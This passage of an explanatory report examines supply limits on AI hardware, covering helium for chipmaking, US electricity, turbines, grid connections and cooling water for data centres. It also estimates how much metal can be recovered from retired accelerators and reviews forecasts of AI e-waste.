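Five cases without a known stoppage are good evidence that chipmakers can handle a partial or short loss of supply, but much weaker evidence that they could handle a long and nearly complete one, which has not happened. In the formula for how long stocks last, a complete cut-off makes $f$ zero, so a factory with three months' stock stops after three months. Paying more does not help if there is no supply left to buy.

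Timing also helped in several cases. Chipmakers had unsold memory chips in 2019 and plenty of wafers in 2024, and the helium market had a surplus at the start of 2026. Only the drought clearly came at a bad time, during a worldwide chip shortage, and it cut the factories' water by no more than 15%.

Chipmakers' advantage over other buyers will also shrink as they use more of the supply. Krugel estimates that they account for 10–15% of helium demand and reports that this share is rising quickly, while other estimates are already around a quarter. If it reached half and chipmakers kept their full supply, a 29% gap would force everyone else to give up 58% of their helium, even before any was reserved for hospitals. At some point, governments would probably intervene for other users, as Taiwan's government did for industry in 2021.

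Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, apparently thinks the problem is unsolved. In June 2026, he named helium as an overlooked bottleneck for AI, alongside power, according to Zafar (2026), in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*. Hutcheson had judged Intel arguably the best prepared chipmaker, so Tan's warning is unlikely to be an excuse for poor planning.

A war could also cut off several inputs at once. Taiwan gets about a third of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar, so the same conflict threatened both its helium and the fuel for its power plants. The South Korean government identified 14 chipmaking materials that were vulnerable to the war. The scarcest input limits production, so the effects of losing several do not simply add up, but having more inputs at risk makes it more likely that at least one loss will be too large to absorb. As an invented example,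 if each of the 14 had an independent 5% chance of such a loss, the chance of at least one would be about 51%. In practice, losses from one war would not be independent and would tend to occur together.

In a helium shortage, AI chip production would probably be among the last to be cut. Tom's Hardware quotes a Bloomberg Economics analyst who expects chipmakers to give scarce helium to AI chips before less profitable consumer ones. They could do this with processors, because AI uses only about 12% of advanced dies, and with memory, because Samsung and SK Hynix could cut back ordinary memory to protect HBM. But the two kinds of memory share many production steps, so a fab that ran out of helium would stop making both. Because HBM is already scarce, a few weeks' stoppage in South Korea would reduce how many accelerators companies could finish, even if TSMC kept making processors at full speed.

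## Electricity and cooling for data centres

Data centres need electricity to run accelerators and a way to remove the heat they produce. When people say that AI is short of power, they may mean that a region has too few power plants for its busiest hours, that manufacturers cannot deliver turbines and transformers in time, or that developers are waiting for a grid connection. These problems have different causes and solutions.

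A developer can build a large data centre in about 18 to 24 months, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. In the United States, the power supply usually takes longer:

| What the developer waits for | Recent wait | Earlier wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 3–4 years | about 18 months |
| Large transformer | 2–5 years | 18–30 months |
| New gas power plant | 4–6 years | about 2 years |
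| Grid connection for a power plant | 55 months (median, 2023) | under 20 months (median, 2005) |
| Grid connection for a data centre in northern Virginia | up to 7 years | not given |
| High-voltage transmission line | 7–10 years or more | not given |

The turbine and gas plant figures come from *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) gives the medians for power plants. The Virginia figure is from *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the longest transformer wait is from NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*.

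### How much power AI computing uses

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips of each type, $n_i$, by their rated maximum power, $w_i$, and then allowed for everything else in the data centre:

$$P = 2.5 \times \sum_i n_i w_i$$

The factor of 2.5 covers servers, networking, cooling and losses in power equipment. It implies the chips take 40% of the power, the same share that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for GPUs. But the factor comes from a data centre with one type of Nvidia server, and other sites will differ. The estimate also assumes every chip runs at full power, so actual consumption is lower. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a lower figure of about 21 GW for 2025.

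The figure for 2026 is less precise. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts AI's demand in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts and reports that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. At that rate, 30 GW would become 60 GW by the end of 2026 and 960 GW by the end of 2030.

Forecasts for 2030 are much lower. Works in Progress cites a projection of 100 GW for AI worldwide, which would require growth of 27% a year from Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW. Ostrovsky thinks the United States alone could reach 100 GW. The ITU report quotes a forecast by the research organisation RAND of up to 327 GW worldwide, which would require growth of 61% a year. Ontiveros and colleagues expect capacity additions across all types of data centre in the United States to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030.

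### Too little capacity at peak hours

A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, so many of them stand idle the rest of the time. Works in Progress reports that 42% of the Texas grid's capacity went unused for half of 2024. American power plants could therefore produce much more electricity over a year than they do, but they lack spare capacity on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings.

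Grid planners count each power plant by how much it is likely to deliver when supply is tightest, a measure called effective load carrying capability. According to CSIS, PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts nuclear at 95% of its rated capacity, coal at 84%, gas at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. CSIS calculates that American generating capacity has stagnated by this measure since 2010, although rated capacity has grown by 172 GW. It calls the calculation rough because PJM's percentages are applied to the whole country.

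The room for new data centres is what remains after planners subtract peak demand and a safety reserve:

$$\text{headroom} = \text{effective supply} - \text{peak demand} - \text{required reserve}$$

PJM, whose area stretches from Chicago to New Jersey, pays power plants in advance to be available. Its auction for 2027–28 secured about 134.5 GW, 6.5 GW short of its reserve target. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that headroom across the United States is close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. They expect new plants to add only about 15 GW of effective capacity a year, and factories and households will need some of that.

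Data centres could use the idle capacity if they cut their consumption at peak hours. Ostrovsky reports that giving up 0.25% of their annual energy use would free 76 GW on the American grid. That is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that AI suits this arrangement better than most computing, because operators can more easily pause or shift the work.

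Some grid operators now connect data centres earlier if they agree to have their power cut at times. Under a new Texas rule, a 150-megawatt data centre can connect at full size if it lets the grid operator reduce its power to, say, 100 megawatts when transmission lines are overloaded. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes an interim service that lets data centres beside power plants connect before utilities finish upgrading the grid, provided they accept interruptions.

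PJM also wanted to be able to cut off large users without matching new generation. In October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible electricity use could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect contracts and regulation to slow its adoption.

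### Turbines and transformers

A gas plant needs a turbine to drive its generator and a transformer to raise the voltage for transmission. The data centre needs more transformers to lower the voltage again. In 2025, CSIS reported that the main turbine manufacturers had orders running past 2028, and Energy Central reported a backlog until 2029 or later. As a result, Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027.

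American companies built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year, so today's rate is far below the physical limit. But manufacturers would have to expand their factories, and the extra capacity would lose money if orders fell. Ontiveros and colleagues warn that turbine orders may be at a temporary peak, which is a good reason for manufacturers to be cautious.

Estimates of wait times for transformers differ partly because large transformers vary in size and use. NYU DRI adds that China is the largest producer of transformers and other grid equipment, so a trade dispute could make the American shortage worse.

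Developers can avoid the queue for large turbines by buying piston engines, fuel cells or small turbines. Ontiveros and colleagues found that newer suppliers, such as the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, had made the turbine shortage much easier to overcome than many people had feared. These machines usually stand at the data centre, so developers also avoid the wait for a grid connection.

### Grid connections

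Before a utility connects a power plant or data centre, engineers simulate how it would change the flow of electricity at peak demand. If a line or transformer would overload, the utility has to upgrade it. The developer receives a cost estimate and decides whether to go on. A further study covers the physical connection and provides another estimate. The developer then signs an agreement, and the utility starts building. According to Works in Progress, the median power plant that signed in 2023 had waited 34 months to reach the agreement.

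Grid operators have traditionally handled connection requests in the order they arrived. Because applying was cheap, developers submitted speculative projects or applied to connect the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to repeat their studies of projects further back in the queue. One restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

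Queues of requests for grid power are a poor guide to how much anyone will build. At the end of September 2026, the Dallas utility Oncor had requests from data centres for 293 GW, nearly nine times its record peak demand, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Texas has begun to sort large requests before studying them. Oncor put forward 45 GW, and the state's grid operator provisionally accepted all of it, including 10 GW that already had power. An audit in December will check the developers' information.

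Faster studies would remove only part of the delay, because the utility still needs equipment. Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise, for example, 500 megawatts in 2027 and then postpone delivery to 2029 because they cannot get transformers and circuit breakers. The utility often pays no penalty for being late, even when the developer has committed billions of dollars.

In June 2026, FERC told regional grid operators to write their own policies for connecting large users faster (Goldberg, *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies*, 2026). The Energy Department had wanted one national rule. Five operators have since filed separate plans, which Patel compares in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026). PJM proposes to study power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid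 operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). If it keeps to that schedule, data centres in PJM should learn much sooner what upgrades they need, but utilities will still have to build them. For now, developers face more fragmented rules than before (Allsup, *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, 2026).

### Generating power on site and moving elsewhere

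When Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. It installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines to run the site while it waited for a larger connection. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, as evidence of how quickly a company can build this way. But on-site plants still need fuel and air permits, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in neighbourhoods near the Memphis turbines.

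On a grid, many power plants can cover for one that fails. A data centre with its own plant has to buy spare generators, which is very expensive if it aims for the traditional 99.999% uptime, or about five minutes of downtime a year. AI companies have made on-site power cheaper by accepting more interruptions. Many of the AI data centres that Meta builds for itself have no backup generators and aim for only 99% uptime, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year. That is four times the 22 hours of shutdown in the peak-hours calculation, so a few companies may already be able to tolerate the cuts that grid operators want.

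Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. Developers plan to connect most of these sites to the grid eventually, although Meta designed its Ohio campus to stay off it permanently.

Solar panels with batteries avoid the queue for turbines but require a lot of equipment. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a data centre that uses a steady 1 GW needs at least 4 GW of panels. Covering 16 hours without strong sunlight would take 16 gigawatt-hours of storage, equal to 4 GW of four-hour batteries. Long cloudy periods would require more equipment or a backup gas plant. The United States installed a record 30 GW of solar in 2024, and one such data centre would need more than an eighth of that amount. Using solar to save fuel at a gas-powered site is much easier than running on solar alone.

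Developers can also build where power is available sooner, because AI training doesn't have to be close to users. CSIS reports that Louisiana and Mississippi, which previously had no data-centre capacity, attracted multi-gigawatt projects. Companies could also split a training run between regions. Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

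Electricity seems to be much less of a problem in China than in the United States. Fortune (2025) quotes the technology analyst Rui Ma, who toured China's AI centres and found that people there took the energy supply for granted. One visitor's impressions are limited evidence, but they fit the view that the American shortage comes largely from slow planning and construction.

### What electricity costs an AI company

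Suppose an accelerator costs $35,000 and lasts five years, so the hardware costs $7,000 a year. If it draws 1.5 kW all year at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs

$$1.5 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.08 = \$1{,}051$$

or 13% of the combined cost. The accelerator's price is still realistic, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each in November 2026. But the calculation leaves out the cost of servers, networking and the building. It also allows too little power for the newest chips. With Epoch AI's factor of 2.5, a total of 1.5 kW is enough for a chip rated at only 600 watts.

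The cost of a whole site gives a better estimate. Works in Progress reports that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and its partners are building, will cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW at its peak. The figures in the table are based on spreading $40 billion over five years and assuming that the site always runs at full power.

| | One accelerator | Abilene campus |
|---|---|---|
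| Hardware and construction, per year | $7,000 | $8 billion |
| Electricity at $0.08 per kWh, per year | $1,051 | $841 million |
| Electricity's cost share | 13% | 9.5% |
| Rise in total cost if the power price doubles | 13% | 9.5% |

The doubled price of $0.16 is about what American households pay on average. The real share at Abilene could be somewhat higher, because the buildings will last longer than five years, or lower, because the campus will cost more than $40 billion and won't always run at full power.

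Wholesale electricity in PJM's region cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and a market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Even if a site like Abilene paid 76% more for all its power, its total cost would rise by only about 7%.

Waiting for power costs much more than the power itself. If the Abilene hardware were ready but had no power for a year, its owners would lose $8 billion worth of its useful life. That is $0.76 for each of the 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours the site would have used. The owners would be better off paying nearly ten times the normal price for electricity than leaving the site idle. This explains why xAI was willing to rent generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant.

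Cutting use at peak hours can make sense for the same reason. Losing 22 hours a year would waste about $20 million of Abilene's hardware and construction costs annually, or $100 million over five years. Connecting a day earlier is worth about $22 million, so the cuts are worthwhile if they bring the connection forward by at least five days. This calculation leaves out the cost of interrupting customers, which could be much larger for a company running a chatbot than for one training a model.

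### Is electricity the tightest limit?

CSIS called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Its best evidence was that the largest technology companies could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already had. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* similarly says that a lack of power left Microsoft unable to fulfil $80 billion of cloud orders. Stonepeak is an infrastructure investor and benefits if people believe the country needs more power plants, but a fabricated claim about such a large public company would be easy to expose.

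By late 2026, power no longer looked like the only tight limit. Epoch AI reported in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and the IEA expects the HBM shortage to last through at least 2027. If companies had far more accelerators than they could power, they would have less reason to compete for new ones, because unused chips lose value as better ones come out. This argument isn't conclusive, because some companies may buy early to secure their place in the queue. Still, chips and power seem to have been limiting growth at about the same time, and the CSIS claim now seems to fit particular regions better than the whole country.

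*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main economic reason, given by Ostrovsky, is that power is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably pay for extra generation. Evidence from 2026 mostly supports this argument. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and suppliers of on-site generators have expanded quickly. Ontiveros and colleagues, though pessimistic about the grid, also consider many reports of data-centre delays exaggerated.

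Epoch AI's argument depends increasingly on generators that manufacturers have yet to build. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the market for on-site equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029, about 360 times the capacity of the data centre that xAI brought online in 122 days. Small suppliers have done well so far, but that doesn't prove they can deliver on this scale. The argument is therefore stronger for 2026 than for the end of the decade.

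Works in Progress agrees that power limits growth, but argues that America has enough electricity and that the problem is the process of connecting to the grid. It proposes that developers bid for quicker studies. The huge number of speculative connection requests supports its criticism of the queue. Yet in PJM, about 57 GW of power plants have finished their studies and still aren't running. Since 2020, developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed connection agreements, largely because of permit refusals, supply delays and financing problems. An auction for faster studies would not have solved those problems.

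The explanation in Works in Progress also has to account for PJM's 6.5 GW shortfall. Slow connections plausibly helped cause it by keeping new plants off the grid for years, but speeding up connections cannot quickly supply the missing plants when turbines take three or four years to arrive. For a developer who starts now, the connection is often the longest wait, and on-site generation is the best way to avoid it. If many developers generate power on site, the supply of generating equipment will become a tighter limit than grid connections.

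### Cooling and local water supplies

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. In modern AI data centres, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a separate water circuit, which releases it outdoors. The operator can cool that water with fans and refrigeration or by letting some of it evaporate.

A litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, or two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour, as it evaporates, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 litres. A 100-megawatt site that removed all its heat this way would evaporate 3.6 million litres a day.

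Dry cooling uses very little water but more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather. Suppose a site has a 100-megawatt connection. If evaporative cooling adds 5% to the computers' power use, about 95 megawatts remain for computing. If dry cooling adds 20%, about 83 megawatts remain, an eighth less. These percentages are invented, but they show why access to water matters more when a site cannot get extra power.

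*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and public records, reports that 70–90% of the water data centres take evaporates, compared with an average of 12% for public water supplies. A data centre's peak-day demand can be 6 to more than 30 times its average, while other users' peaks are only 1.5 to 2.5 times theirs. Data centres may account for only 0.6–1.1% of American public water withdrawals by 2030, but annual totals don't show the main difficulty, which is that utilities have to supply them on the hottest day, when everyone else also uses more.

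Akinade and colleagues measure a data centre's burden on the local water utility by dividing its peak-day evaporation by the most water the utility can deliver in a day. At ten American sites, the result ranged from 0.2% to 134%. At 134%, the utility could not meet the data centre's peak demand even if it cut off every other customer.

The supply of water from a river or reservoir can also limit cooling. Akinade and colleagues cite an estimate that river flow around Phoenix during a drought could support only 175 megawatts of computing while leaving enough water for the environment. The same calculation gives more than 9,000 gigawatts for The Dalles, Oregon, on the Columbia River, so the river's flow effectively doesn't limit computing there. However, further expansion at The Dalles requires more water from a federal reservoir and an environmental review.

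Where pipes or treatment plants limit the water supply, utilities can expand them, but slowly. In Lebanon, Indiana, the city must finish expanding its system before a Meta campus can receive its full water supply. This will take an estimated six years, as long as some data centres wait for power.

Data centre developers can switch to dry cooling where water is scarce, if they have enough electricity. Google did so in Uruguay after the country's worst drought in seven decades and public opposition to a data centre that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. Akinade and colleagues note that some industry analysts now see water, not power, as the emerging limit on where companies can build, but this seems too strong for most places. Water is most likely to stop a project where the grid also has no spare capacity, since dry cooling needs the most extra power on hot afternoons,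 when households also turn up their air conditioning.

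## What can be recovered from retired AI hardware

Retired AI hardware contains many of the metals that new hardware needs, so recycling it could ease a shortage. But recyclers recover mainly copper and precious metals, and almost none of the gallium, germanium, tantalum or rare earths. There is also little AI hardware to recycle yet, because companies bought most of their accelerators in the past few years and are still using them.

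### From the server rack to the refinery

Parts leave a data centre at different times. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a paper on software that sorts discarded data-centre parts, says that drives wear out, memory and fans fail, and operators often replace accelerators long before they retire the server. Someone then has to decide whether each part can be reused, needs repair or is useful only for its metals.

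Selling a working accelerator earns far more than scrapping it. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of a computing cluster built from second-hand GPUs, found A100 cards on eBay for $1,900 in March 2026. The copper in a card is worth about $20 at October's price, the palladium about $10, and the gold $6 even at $150 a gram. Together they are worth about 2% of the resale price. Nvidia's older V100 sold for only $60, so scrapping becomes a realistic alternative once a card is old enough.

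Some owners destroy working hardware to protect the data on it. Kees Baldé, a United Nations e-waste researcher, told Scientific American that customer data makes AI equipment harder to recycle, but that large technology companies can afford to erase it (*Generative AI Is Poised to Worsen the E-Waste Crisis*). This mainly affects drives, since an accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

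When nobody wants the retired hardware, workers remove the cables, heatsinks, metal cases and circuit boards, and machines shred much of the rest. Magnets pull out the steel, and a rapidly changing magnetic field throws pieces of aluminium and copper away from the plastic.

The circuit boards go to a copper smelter. The plastic burns, and gold, silver, palladium and platinum dissolve in the molten copper. Tantalum, rare earths and most of the gallium combine with oxygen instead and float to the top in a glassy waste called slag. Germanium ends up partly in the slag and partly in the flue dust.

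The refinery casts the copper into plates, hangs them in acid and passes a current through them. Pure copper builds up on a second set of plates, while the precious metals mostly sink to the bottom as a sludge. Another plant then separates the sludge into gold, silver and other metals.

### Which metals come back

*Recycling Rates of Metals*, a 2011 review for the UN Environment Programme, is the broadest comparison of recycling rates, but it is old. It estimated how much of each metal in discarded products returned to use. The table compares its estimates with what a modern smelter can recover from the boards it receives.

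| Metal | Recovered from boards at a modern smelter | Recovered from discarded products worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | over 95% | about half |
| Gold | over 95% | 10–15% (electronics only) |
| Palladium | over 95% | 5–10% (electronics only) |
| Gallium, germanium, tantalum, rare earths | little or none | under 1% |

Most of the lost gold and palladium never reaches a smelter. Only 22.3% of the world's 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022 was documented as collected and recycled. Shredding loses more of the metal, because gold dust sticks to steel and plastic. Chancerel and colleagues found in 2009 that only about a quarter of the gold and palladium entering a German plant came out in material from which a refiner could extract it. Data-centre operators should do better on collection, since they have thousands of similar machines in one place, but they still lose gold if the recycler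 shreds the boards with everything else.

Gallium and germanium are hard to recover partly because they are thinly spread through other material. The layer of gallium compound in a gallium nitride power chip is a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Gold is also scarce in electronics, at about 27 grams per tonne in an A100, but recyclers can recover it because it follows the copper through the smelter and costs over $100 a gram. Gallium goes into the slag, and even at $3 a gram it is worth far less.

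Tantalum and rare earths are easier to recover if recyclers remove the parts that contain them before shredding the hardware. Most of the tantalum is in capacitors on the circuit boards, and most of the rare earths are in magnets inside drives and fans. Shredding breaks the magnets into powder that clings to the steel, and the rare earths then end up in the steelmaker's slag.

Overall recycling rates can hide these losses. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites a European waste organisation that reused or recycled 81% of the mass of the servers it collected. It cautions that this probably favours bulk materials, because removing critical ones by hand often costs more than they are worth. A recycler could recover 90% of the metal in an A100, by mass, by recovering only the copper.

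### What companies have reused so far

Microsoft reported that it reused or recycled 90.9% of its retired servers and components in 2024. This figure combines two very different outcomes, because a reused memory module replaces a new one, while a recycled module yields only a little copper and gold. Google's figure is more informative because it counts only reuse. The company reported that 29% of the components it used to build, maintain and upgrade servers in 2023 came from reused stock.

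Memory is a good candidate for reuse, especially during the current shortage, but new processors often cannot use old modules directly. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described a prototype server that gets around this with CXL, a connection that lets a processor use an older type of memory. The server also had reused drives and a more efficient processor. The researchers estimated that such servers could cut a data centre's total carbon emissions by about 8%, but their design study did not count how many reused modules are in service.

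HBM is much harder to reuse because it shares a package with the processor. The practical way to reuse it is to keep the whole accelerator running.

Two projects have recovered magnets from hard drives. In one of them, in 2019, Seagate put magnet assemblies from about 6,100 old Google drives into other drives, which Google then used in a data centre. Reusing the assemblies avoids melting or dissolving the magnets, but they must fit the new drives.

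The Microsoft and Western Digital pilot, announced in 2025, dissolved the metals instead. It processed about 50,000 pounds (23 tonnes) of shredded drives and related parts and recovered over 90% of the rare earths. If magnets made up 2% of that weight and rare earths 30% of the magnets, the yield was at most about 140 kilograms. The IEA's 3% estimate implies that new data centres will need over 10,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2030. The pilot is good evidence that the chemistry works, even on shredded drives, but a recycler would need far more drives to affect the market.

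Operators can also move old equipment to lighter work. GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay run intensively for five or six years and then for several more in less demanding systems, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Reconditioning extends the life of its storage by about half, to nine years.

Replacing old equipment can be better for the environment than keeping it, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, tested five generations of Nvidia GPUs and found that whether replacement helps depends on the location, the workload and the type of environmental damage considered. An upgrade may reduce carbon emissions but use up more metal.

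### The forecast of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes

*E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, Nature Computational Science) contains the best-known forecast of AI's e-waste. It estimates how much computing large language models would need, then converts that into servers and then into the weight of discarded equipment. The forecast assumes a standard server with Nvidia H100 chips that companies replace after three years, according to IBJ's *AI boom could unleash global surge in electronic waste*.

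The forecast has four growth scenarios, which *Garbage Out*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists as 41%, 85%, 115% and 136% a year. The first is growth in hardware manufacturing, and the others are growth in demand for computing. Without measures to reduce waste, the forecast waste for 2020–2030 is 1.2 to 5.0 million tonnes. The highest scenario includes 1.5 million tonnes of circuit boards and 0.5 million tonnes of batteries.

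Many people have mistaken this total for a yearly figure. DW's *E-waste from AI computers could 'escalate beyond control'* (2024), for example, gives 5 million tonnes "per year" in one place and the correct total in another. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Generative AI is creating looming e-waste challenges* (2024) gives the yearly forecast, which rises from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to between 0.4 and 2.5 million tonnes in 2030. In the highest scenario, half of the eleven-year total comes in the last year. Even 2.5 million tonnes would be about 3% of the 82 million tonnes of e-waste expected worldwide in 2030.

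Wang and colleagues also estimate that companies could avoid 16% of the waste with more efficient chips and models, 42% by reusing parts, and 62% by keeping servers for one more year. Combining these measures could avoid 86%. Most of this reduction comes from buying fewer servers or using them longer, and little of it depends on recovering metals.

The 62% reduction in waste is probably mostly a delay, with much of the waste still arriving after the forecast ends in 2030. In the highest scenario, yearly waste rises nearly a thousandfold in seven years, or about 2.7-fold a year. If every server retires a year later, each year's waste falls to the previous year's level. That is a drop of 1 − 1/2.7, or 63%, almost exactly the published figure.

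### How long accelerators stay in service

The three-year life looks too short. It resembles an old accounting convention that Amazon dropped in 2020, when it lengthened the assumed life of its servers from three years to four (SiliconANGLE, *Resetting GPU depreciation*, 2025). Cloud companies have since kept their GPUs for much longer. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google retired its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft retired its V100s eight years after theirs. Cards bought after the launch were younger than that when they were retired.

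Newer chips seem to be following the same pattern. According to the software engineer Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after their launch.

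Some shorter estimates of chip lifespan measure only how long chips are used for training, which can end years before they become e-waste. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last time a developer used it to train one of the ten largest models. CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) quotes experts who expect chips to last only 18 months to three years in training, followed by several more years of lighter use.

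Breakdowns also explain few retirements. Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model count interruptions to the job, and most GPU memory errors need only a restart, so the 9% yearly failure rate sometimes quoted from those records is not a replacement rate. Zeoli reports that technicians at Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. The H100 figure is very uncertain because it rests on only two replacements. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that each GPU server at Delta was available 99.5% of the time.

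The better argument for short chip lives is economic. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that a chip can be obsolete while it still works, because newer ones do the same job more cheaply. By Zeoli's figures, an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, and its rental price has fallen 18% a year. If that decline continues, its rent would cover its running costs for roughly another five to seven years.

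That calculation assumes the owner has no better use for the electricity. Where power is limited and a new accelerator would fit in the same place, replacing the A100 makes sense much earlier. But new accelerators often need stronger power supplies and liquid cooling that older buildings lack. The shortage of new chips has also made old ones more valuable, and it helped push one-year H100 rental prices up by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If chip supply caught up with demand, companies might retire many old accelerators at once.

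### A lower forecast for 2030

A newer study by the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao estimates 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes of AI e-waste a year by 2030 (VU Amsterdam, *New estimate of AI e-waste*, 2026). De Vries-Gao assumed that AI servers last four to six years and used TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to estimate how many manufacturers could build. According to Resource Recycling (2026), the earlier forecast counted every server that runs some AI work as an AI server, although many also do other work.

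The top of the new estimate's range is roughly a tenth of the old top, and the bottom is about a third of the earlier 400,000 tonnes. Resource Recycling describes the new estimate as roughly a tenth of the old one, which is accurate only for the top of the range.

Epoch AI's power figures provide an independent check. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and its GPUs draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. If the chips use 40% of a site's power, a gigawatt site holds about 71,000 of these servers, or 9,300 tonnes. The 30 GW of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would then correspond to about 280,000 tonnes of servers. The table assumes that this total doubles every year and that every server retires at the same age.

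| Server life | Year of purchase if retired in 2030 | Capacity bought that year | Waste in 2030 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2027 | 60 GW | 560,000 |
| 4 years | 2026 | 30 GW | 280,000 |
| 5 years | 2025 | 15 GW | 140,000 |
| 6 years | 2024 | 7.5 GW | 70,000 |

If servers last four and a half to five years, the result falls within de Vries-Gao's range. The low end of Wang and colleagues' forecast is still possible if servers last only three years. Their high end is very hard to believe, because for 2.5 million tonnes of servers to retire in 2030 after three years, companies would have to buy about 270 GW of them in 2027, nine times everything sold by the end of 2025.

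The scenarios' growth rates have proved more accurate than their assumed server life. According to Zeoli, the four largest buyers' capital spending rose from about $230 billion in 2024 to $380 billion in 2025, and they planned about $670 billion for 2026. These increases of 65% and 76% are near the 85% scenario, although some of the spending goes to buildings and higher prices. If servers last at least four years, further growth can have little effect on waste in 2030, because companies have already bought most of the machines that will retire by then.

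### The ceiling on recycled supply

Fast growth limits how much new hardware companies could make from old hardware, even with excellent recycling. Suppose AI companies need an amount $M$ of a metal this year and their needs grow by a factor $g$ each year. Hardware that lasts $L$ years and retires now contains the metal they bought $L$ years ago, which was $M/g^L$. If recyclers recover a share $r$ of it, the fraction of new demand that scrap can meet is

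$$\frac{r \, M/g^L}{M} = \frac{r}{g^L}$$

If demand doubles every year, hardware lasts five years and 90% of its material is recovered, scrap meets 2.8% of new demand (0.9/32). If demand grows by only 5% a year, scrap meets about 71%. The table shows how the result changes with the life of the hardware, keeping recovery at 90%.

| Yearly growth in material | 3-year life | 5-year life | 8-year life |
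|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ($g$ = 1.05) | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| 30% ($g$ = 1.3) | 41% | 24% | 11% |
| 100% ($g$ = 2) | 11% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

The growth factor refers to the amount of material used, which grows more slowly than computing because chips improve. Suppose computing used for training grows fourfold a year and 40% of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from using more chips. The number of chips then grows by a factor of $4^{0.4}$, or about 1.74, each year. If each chip needs the same amount of metal, scrap could meet 5.6% of demand after five years. Using the growth in computing instead would wrongly give 0.09%.

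Recycled copper can meet a smaller share of new demand than the accelerators' short life suggests, because most of a data centre's copper is in the longer-lived power and cooling equipment. At Jean Zay, the power equipment is assumed to last 25 years and the cooling equipment 20. If demand for material grew by 30% a year, scrap from 25-year-old equipment would meet only about 0.1% of new demand.

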